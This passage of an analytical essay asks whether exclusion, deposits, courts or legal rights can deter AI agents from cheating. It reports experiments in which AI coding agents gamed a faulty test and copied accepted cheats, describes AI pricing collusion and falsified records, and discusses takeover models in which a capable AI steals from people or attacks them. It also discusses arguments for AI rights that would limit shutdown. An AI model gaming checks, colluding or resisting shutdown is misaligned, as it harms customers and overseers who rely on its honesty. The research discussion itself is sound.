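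So AI agents may not automatically side with an AI that has cheated people. They may be less fair if they can't tell whether a complaint comes from a person, as is often the case with anonymous accounts. Dividing points is also much simpler than choosing a supplier, where price and quality matter too.

### When a group accepts a cheat

Accepting an agent that cheats may lead other AI agents to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, fixing the designs and predictions in advance. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They were told not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

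Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. When agents could see that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments, including these, used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model Vaid tested, but agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

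That is some evidence that developers could train models to honour exclusions. But Vaid also cites work by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheating far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

Punishing a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheat had received a penalty. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission, but that they also learn a working method from the record.

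Warnings worked better when agents had not seen that the system had accepted the cheating. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheating, compared with 82% if the record showed that it had. If the same is true of markets, people who want AI agents to avoid a dishonest seller should warn them before the seller has built up a record of successful sales.

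Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Whether agents kept cheating seemed to depend on what they could remember. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

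These agents were writing code, so they had no customers or money to lose. If similar imitation happened in trade, a market that accepted excluded agents might fill with cheats. Buyers would then pay less, so an excluded agent would gain less by trading there. A public list of cheats could also spread cheating if it described their methods in enough detail for others to copy. Both points are inferences from the coding experiments.

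### Reputation registries for AI agents

A public record could let AI agents that trade with each other see people's complaints. The best-known attempt at one is *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain with three registries. The first gives each AI agent an identity and links to a description of its services, the second stores ratings, and the third stores independent checks of an agent's work.

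The original proposal let clients rate an agent only if the agent had authorised them when it accepted the job. In the version that went live in January 2026, anyone can rate an agent except its owner and the accounts authorised to run it. A cheated person with a blockchain account can therefore post a complaint that AI buyers can read. But people who have never dealt with the agent can also rate it, and its owner can do so by opening another account.

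*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The registry for independent checks was not yet in use on those blockchains.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
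| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 out of 100 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers as coordinated if their accounts got their first funds from the same source. This test probably flags some honest reviewers, since one company may fund thousands of agents. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for the lack of evidence behind the ratings. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of USDC payment that x402 uses.

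Even honest ratings are hard to compare, because the standard doesn't set a scale. On Ethereum, ratings tagged "review" include scores out of 5 and scores out of 100, so a 4 could be a high score or a very low one. The standard also allows negative numbers and extremely large ones. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, with an average of 99.9, but a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Buyers can count only ratings from reviewers they trust, but they first need a way to tell which reviewers to trust.

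The registries have kept growing. Shen and colleagues counted 530,266 registrations and 505,567 ratings on 16 blockchains by 1 September 2026. The ratings came from only 21,872 accounts, an average of about 23 each. A single account wrote all the ratings on the Gnosis blockchain.

An excluded agent might avoid its record by starting again under a new name or buying an established identity, since owners can transfer ERC-8004 identities like other digital property. It might also get a better score by registering on another blockchain, since Xiong and colleagues found no significant correlation between the same agents' scores on different blockchains.

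Raising a bad score would often cost an agent less than accepting a lower price. Half of the agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace on Base had received about 70 cents or less. On sales of 70 cents, the 14.4% discount in the earlier example would cost an agent about 10 cents, while raising its score past 90 would typically cost less than a third of a cent.

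## What would keep exclusion effective, and when is it better that it fails?

A boycott fails when the excluded agent can earn nearly as much elsewhere. People who want a boycott to work can try to reduce w̄, the agent's income after exclusion, by pressuring its partners and suppliers or by stopping it from returning under a new name. They can also use deposits and lawsuits to reduce α, what the agent gains by cheating.

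| Measure | What changes in W ≥ (1−δ)α + δw̄ | Who has to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order sanctions | w̄ falls because fewer traders deal with the agent | Those traders' own customers |
| Identities tied to an operator | w̄ falls because a new name no longer gives a fresh start | Marketplaces and buyers, by refusing unregistered agents |
| Refusal by suppliers | w̄ falls because the agent's costs rise | Almost every supplier of at least one essential input |
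| Forfeited deposits | α falls by the size of the deposit | Someone neutral who holds the money and decides who cheated |
| Courts and liability | α falls by the damages a cheat can expect to pay | Victims who sue, and a court that can reach the cheat's assets |

### Punishing an excluded agent's partners

A second-order sanction, which punishes those who trade with a cheat, can make an AI trader turn away a known cheat even when the deal is profitable. Suppose a trader saves 1 a period by buying from an excluded agent that charges less than its competitors. Each period, there is a one in ten chance that the trader's human customers find out and leave for good. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, the trader stops buying from the cheat only if its human customers bring it a profit of at least 2.1 a period. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, that minimum rises to 12.1. The sanction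 can't deter a trader without human customers, just as guilds that punished members for breaking an embargo couldn't deter outsiders.

For exclusion to work, human customers must also leave good suppliers that buy from the excluded agent. Most would find it hard even to learn who their suppliers buy from. An AI trader might use dozens of small services to complete one job, and some of those might buy from the excluded agent without knowing it.

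People could leave the monitoring to AI agents, but this has a weakness. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models competition between AI systems that share some of their resources with people and misaligned ones that keep everything. In the model, systems that keep more grow faster, so the misaligned ones spread unless punishment, such as losing customers, offsets their advantage.

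Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the AI population they watch, because fewer monitors from within it do their job as misaligned systems multiply. Suppose well-behaved systems leave 10% of their resources to people, and a misaligned system loses half of its resources when caught. Monitors then have to catch at least a fifth of the misaligned systems to stop them from spreading. Monitors from the same population that would catch 40% if all of them were well behaved can't stop the spread once more than half the population is misaligned. The same reasoning suggests that people shouldn't rely only on AI buyers to enforce a boycott of AI sellers.

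### Tying agents to an operator

Customers can boycott an operator only if they can find out which one is responsible. Arbel and colleagues imagine a household's AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection. The copies consult AI agents from other companies. Three months later, investigators discover that the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. One agent in the chain approved the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

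Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which connects each action to a human, from "thick" identity, which groups AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals. They think the ID systems some researchers have proposed for AI could provide only thin identity. That may be enough for boycotting operators, but punishing the AI itself without targeting the wrong copy requires thick identity.

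One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and appear in court, and the law would require it to disclose its owners. An action would count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI in charge could give other AI systems limited permission to use the certificate, and it would have reason to choose them carefully, because a system with different goals might waste the company's money or get it sued. A-corps that chose badly would tend to run out of money, so those that survived should each behave like a single agent with something to lose.

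Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough operators to adopt registration voluntarily. Even if a law required it, an unregistered agent could still sell to anyone who didn't ask for a certificate, and a dishonest operator could pay someone else to be the registered owner. Registration therefore reduces w̄ only to the extent that buyers insist on it.

If customers know who operates an agent, they can also respond to its cheating by boycotting all of that operator's agents. Suppose an operator runs ten agents that each earn 7 a period. As before, δ is 0.9 and cheating brings in 20. The threat of a boycott of all ten deters the operator from letting one agent cheat as long as each could earn less than about 6.9 a period elsewhere. If customers boycotted only the agent that cheated, that limit would be 5.6. The limit also falls to 5.6 if all ten agents cheat at once, because the operator then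 gains ten times as much from cheating.

Hadfield and Koh point out that people's legal identities also had to be invented. The Chinese state of Qin imposed surnames in the fourth century BCE to tax and conscript people. Companies today must register before they can sue or be sued. AI agents have no comparable system. Hadfield and Koh also ask whether an agent that broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist forever.

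Whether exclusion deters cheating depends partly on how much an excluded agent can earn elsewhere. In the running example, where an honest agent earns 7, a ban of four periods is enough if the agent can earn 2 elsewhere. If it can earn 5, the ban has to last thirteen periods, and above about 5.6 even a permanent ban is too weak. Longer bans make it harder to forgive mistakes. They also make old records more important, and Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify theirs. They also ask whether agents should be able to sell their records to each other, which could create a market for reputations.

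### Refusal by suppliers

Companies that sell computing or handle payments can make it expensive for an excluded agent to stay in business, but they lose sales by refusing to serve it. If only one supplier ignores the boycott, it can charge the agent a high price because the agent has no other supplier. In the earlier example, an excluded agent still earned 6 a period from AI customers after normal running costs. A lone supplier could charge nearly all of that, so the agent would still have little to gain by cheating. If two suppliers ignore the boycott and compete on price, the agent keeps most of the 6, and the threat of exclusion no longer deters it from cheating.

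Mohseni proves that if an AI that depends on people can buy the same input from several identical groups of them, the groups undercut one another until none is better off than it would be without a deal. A boycott by suppliers therefore needs either a single essential supplier or an agreement that the suppliers have reason to keep. It also has to include suppliers abroad, who may see the boycott as a chance to win business.

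### Deposits

A deposit deters cheating even if the agent can earn as much elsewhere. Suppose the agent hands over an amount D before each sale and gets it back immediately after an honest one. A cheat loses the deposit, so α falls by D and the honesty condition becomes

W ≥ (1−δ)(α − D) + δw̄.

If W is 7 and outside work pays 6, a deposit of 4 is enough to restore honesty in the running example. If outside work also pays 7, exclusion doesn't deter cheating, but a deposit of 13 still works because it takes away the extra gain from cheating.

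The agent has to get the deposit back quickly or earn interest on it. If each deposit sat idle for a whole period, no deposit, however large, would deter cheating in this example, because an honest agent would bear the cost of tying up money again and again, while a cheat who moved to a market without deposits would not. Over time, that cost would exactly cancel the penalty for cheating.

Someone also has to decide who cheated. Paying the forfeited deposit to the buyer would encourage false accusations, as compensation did in Harbord's model. A program can settle only disputes about work that it can check, as is true of smart contracts.

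Deposits are most practical for small purchases, because the seller can afford to deposit as much as it could steal. AI sellers in the experiment misled buyers less often when they could lose a deposit, which suggests that immediate penalties influence current models. For large contracts, deposits favour sellers who already have money. *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that wealthy owners may have more capable agents, which could win better deals and make their owners richer still. Large deposits could make this worse by keeping poorer competitors out.

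### Courts and liability

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model an ordinary sale as a prisoner's dilemma, as Milgrom and colleagues do. An honest buyer and seller each get a payoff of 3, but someone who cheats an honest partner gets 5. When a court can award damages, the cheat and the victim each end up with 2, so honesty is the better choice. This is true however many other customers the cheat could find.

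Salib and Goldstein doubt that informal punishment can replace courts in an economy with many advanced AI systems. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours could settle disputes without much help from the law, but those neighbours lived in small communities and kept dealing with the same people. Salib and Goldstein expect trade with AI systems to be complex, widespread and often between strangers.

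Courts have limits too. Suppose an agent would lose nothing from exclusion because it could earn 7 in an outside market. To deter it from stealing 20, the damages it pays must then average 13. If only a quarter of victims sue and collect, each award must be 52, but an agent that owns less than 52 can lose only what it owns. Making the operator pay would help if a court could find the operator and seize its assets.

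The law may also not hold the operator liable. Hadfield and Koh note that few legal systems hold people liable for harm they couldn't foresee or prevent, and an operator who tells an agent to make a million dollars may have little idea how it will do so. Holding operators responsible for everything their agents do would give them reason to be careful, but would also make them reluctant to use agents for open-ended work. *Governing AI Agents* adds that ordinary monitoring and enforcement can fail because agents act too quickly and for reasons that are too hard to interpret. It calls for new legal and technical systems to make agents' activities visible and help courts assign liability.

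Governments could combine courts with exclusion by licensing agents. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure might need special training and be allowed to operate only on approved platforms. A regulator could then withdraw a dishonest agent's licence. This wouldn't require thousands of people to learn about the offence and act on it, as a customer boycott does. But agents could still get around the ban by trading on unapproved platforms.

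### What an inescapable boycott would cost

Stopping all outsiders from trading with excluded agents would also harm honest agents excluded by mistake. In the running example, such an agent loses 20 in today's terms if it can earn 5 a period elsewhere, and 70 if it can earn nothing. Either loss is enough to deter an agent from stealing 20, so closing the outside market completely makes the mistake three and a half times as harmful without preventing any more thefts of that size. The harsher punishment would be useful only against agents that could steal more.

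A group can also use the threat of exclusion to extract money, for example by charging agents a fee to stay off its blacklist. An outside market limits this fee, even if agents never use that market. If an honest agent could earn 5 elsewhere, the group could charge at most about 0.5 a period before the agent would do better by cheating and leaving. If the group could close every outside market, it could charge 5 a period and the agent would still be honest.

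A group can use exclusion to enforce almost any rule, including one that keeps prices high. Sheilagh Ogilvie, one of Greif's critics in the debate about the Maghribi traders, has argued that merchant guilds largely used it this way. She says guilds lasted for centuries because they benefited both their members and the rulers who gave them exclusive trading rights in return for money and political support, while customers paid higher prices and many other people lost the chance to trade. Greif's view that guilds protected merchants against dishonest rulers may also be right, since a guild could use its control over members for both purposes.

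AI sellers might form such cartels without anyone telling them to. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments in which separate pricing systems learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and a study of German petrol stations that found similar effects. They also suggest that a company could sell AI agents that were particularly good at keeping prices high. If these agents could shut out any seller who charged less, customers would lose access to the lower prices.

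Giving this power to a few suppliers creates another risk. In one of Mohseni's numerical examples, a small group controls something an AI needs. Even if the AI doesn't care about people, the group remains better off than it was before AI until the AI is almost independent. Everyone else loses this protection much earlier and has to rely on the AI's goodwill. A computing company that could exclude any agent might use that power to protect customers or its own profits, so customers would have to trust the company as well as the agents.

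Even without such abuse, keeping an outside market open can be more efficient. AI agents can make it easier to search for sellers and compare prices, and restricting trade to a closed group gives up much of this benefit. Hadfield and Koh also note that permanent records can lead buyers to concentrate on a few agents with long histories, so erasing some records may help good newcomers. As in Kranton's model, a market can be worth having even if it weakens older ways of enforcing promises.

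It is better for exclusion to fail when the accusation is false, or when the group is protecting its profits rather than its customers. It may also be better when the excluded agent is guilty but sells to buyers who can check its work before paying, because those sales are useful and give it little chance to cheat again. But they still weaken the threat of exclusion in the market where it cheated, so the case for allowing them is strongest if that market can use deposits or courts to deter cheating instead.

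### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein argue that AI systems should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They mean future AI systems that can make long-term plans, have goals that conflict with people's, and are powerful enough to be dangerous. Under current law, such a system's owner can take everything it earns and shut it down. If the system expects this, threatening it with further punishment does little to deter it. In the honesty condition, both W and w̄ are zero for the AI itself, whatever the operator earns.

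They first describe a world without AI rights. If people and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets a payoff of 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side therefore does better by attacking, whatever the other does. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because the winner could destroy the court meant to enforce it.

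Contracts for ordinary goods and services are small enough for courts to enforce. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. If each such sale is worth 3 to each side, then after 1,667 sales each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that it is still a stable outcome for both sides to attack, because neither wants to be the only one at peace. They think legal rights would help by showing AI systems that people intend to cooperate.

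The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of sales required. But if future sales are discounted too heavily, no number is enough. An endless series of sales is worth 3/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor from one sale to the next, and this exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. This condition is easier to meet if the two sides trade often. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, about 176 sales a year would be enough.

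Once an AI has property and income, courts can fine it or bar it from certain transactions, much as a dishonest lawyer can lose a licence. Salib and Goldstein would also forbid AI systems to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight. They would base fines for such offences on how much power the AI gained, since it might not have harmed anyone yet.

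*The case for AI property rights* adds that AI systems with property would have reason to protect the legal system that secures it, because taking people's property would weaken the rules that protect their own. This argument is more convincing if AI systems need one another to respect those rules than if one of them can defend its property alone.

AI rights, however, would both strengthen and weaken a boycott. They would strengthen it by raising W, because the AI could keep what it earned from honest work. They would weaken it by raising w̄, because an excluded AI could sign contracts with other AI systems and sue those that didn't pay. Salib and Goldstein suggest that the law could stop recognising an AI's contracts and property if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. Applying the same penalty to fraud would help keep w̄ low, though only for trade that depended on courts.

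*Against Coercion* (2026) argues for stronger rights, under which an AI would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. This would protect a wrongly accused AI from destruction. It would also let a guilty one keep running after every customer had left, so exclusion could reduce its income but not remove it from the market.

Some experts object that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that human rights also conflict, and courts settle these conflicts by weighing the rights involved and following fair procedures. The same approach could let people shut down an AI after a proper hearing. This might protect honest AI systems better than a boycott, which needs no hearing, but it could be too slow in an emergency.

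Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could also help an AI become powerful enough to attack. A moderately powerful AI might cooperate for years, invest its earnings, and turn against people once it no longer feared them. Salib and Goldstein still expect rights to reduce the overall risk, because in their model conflict starts immediately without rights. Anyone who thinks people could control such an AI by other means has less reason to accept that trade-off.

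Salib and Goldstein's argument also requires people to have something worth buying. They think this could remain true even if AI becomes better than people at every task, because an AI may prefer to spend its time on more valuable work and pay people to do the rest. They accept that this could end, for example if AI systems needed the energy that keeps people alive.

Mohseni doubts that trade would protect people for long. Suppose people need a fifth of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about them will give them that much for their work only if it would lose more than a fifth of its output without them. Once the AI can produce over 80% of its output alone, trade can't keep people as well off as before, even if their work still adds something. This is true whatever rights the AI has.

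### When people can't punish an AI

Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that is far more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, and can buy or steal it. If it steals, people can pay to recover the zinc and punish the AI, perhaps by fining it or limiting its computing power. The punishment is harsh enough that the AI would rather trade than steal and be punished.

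In this model, the AI trades honestly if people would lose less by punishing a theft than by accepting it. Otherwise it steals, because it knows they won't punish it. Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate some thefts for this reason, as they already tolerate some crime. A fraud worth a fifth of a cent would be an obvious example, unless punishing it cost even less.

Thompson then assumes that the AI is too powerful for anyone to punish, but that it has equally powerful rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that steals less. The AI can take everything, which makes them leave, or take a smaller amount each period and keep them. Thompson calls taking the smaller amount "skimming". Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything once, T what it gets each period by skimming, and s what it can still take each period after people leave. It skims if

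T ≥ (1−δ)S + δs.

This is the honesty condition with skimming in place of honest work. If S is 20 and T is 7, an AI with a δ of 0.9 skims as long as s is below about 5.6. Here people have the outside option, and the better it is, the less the AI can take after they leave. Competition between AI systems can therefore help people leave an AI that treats them badly, though it can also help an excluded agent find customers.

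Thompson assumes that honest trade earns the AI less than even s, so the AI skims and never trades honestly. Being able to leave therefore limits theft but doesn't end it. It limits theft only if people can move what they produce and find a rival that takes less. Leaving no longer helps if the AI systems agree to take the same amount, or if one of them controls every place people could go.

A single dominant AI may still limit what it takes if it is patient, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Thompson compares this to a ruler who taxes people but leaves them enough to keep working, and the same inequality applies with taxes in place of skimming. Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it could survive indefinitely, and warns that designing AI to care only about the short term could make it more likely to steal.

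If the AI has only one chance to take anything, people can produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance for what they will deliver later. Suppose trading is worth 5 to the AI and leaving people alone is worth 4. The AI will pay if it values the later delivery at 80% or more of what the same delivery would be worth today. A less patient AI leaves people alone, and they remain poor. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

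These results depend on the AI losing something when people leave or stop working. If it could get as much by running the zinc mines itself as by skimming or taxing, s would equal T, and it would take everything no matter how patient it was. Thompson suggests that an AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them. But it might still want the land and energy they use, and Mohseni expects any AI whose goals have no natural limit to want them.
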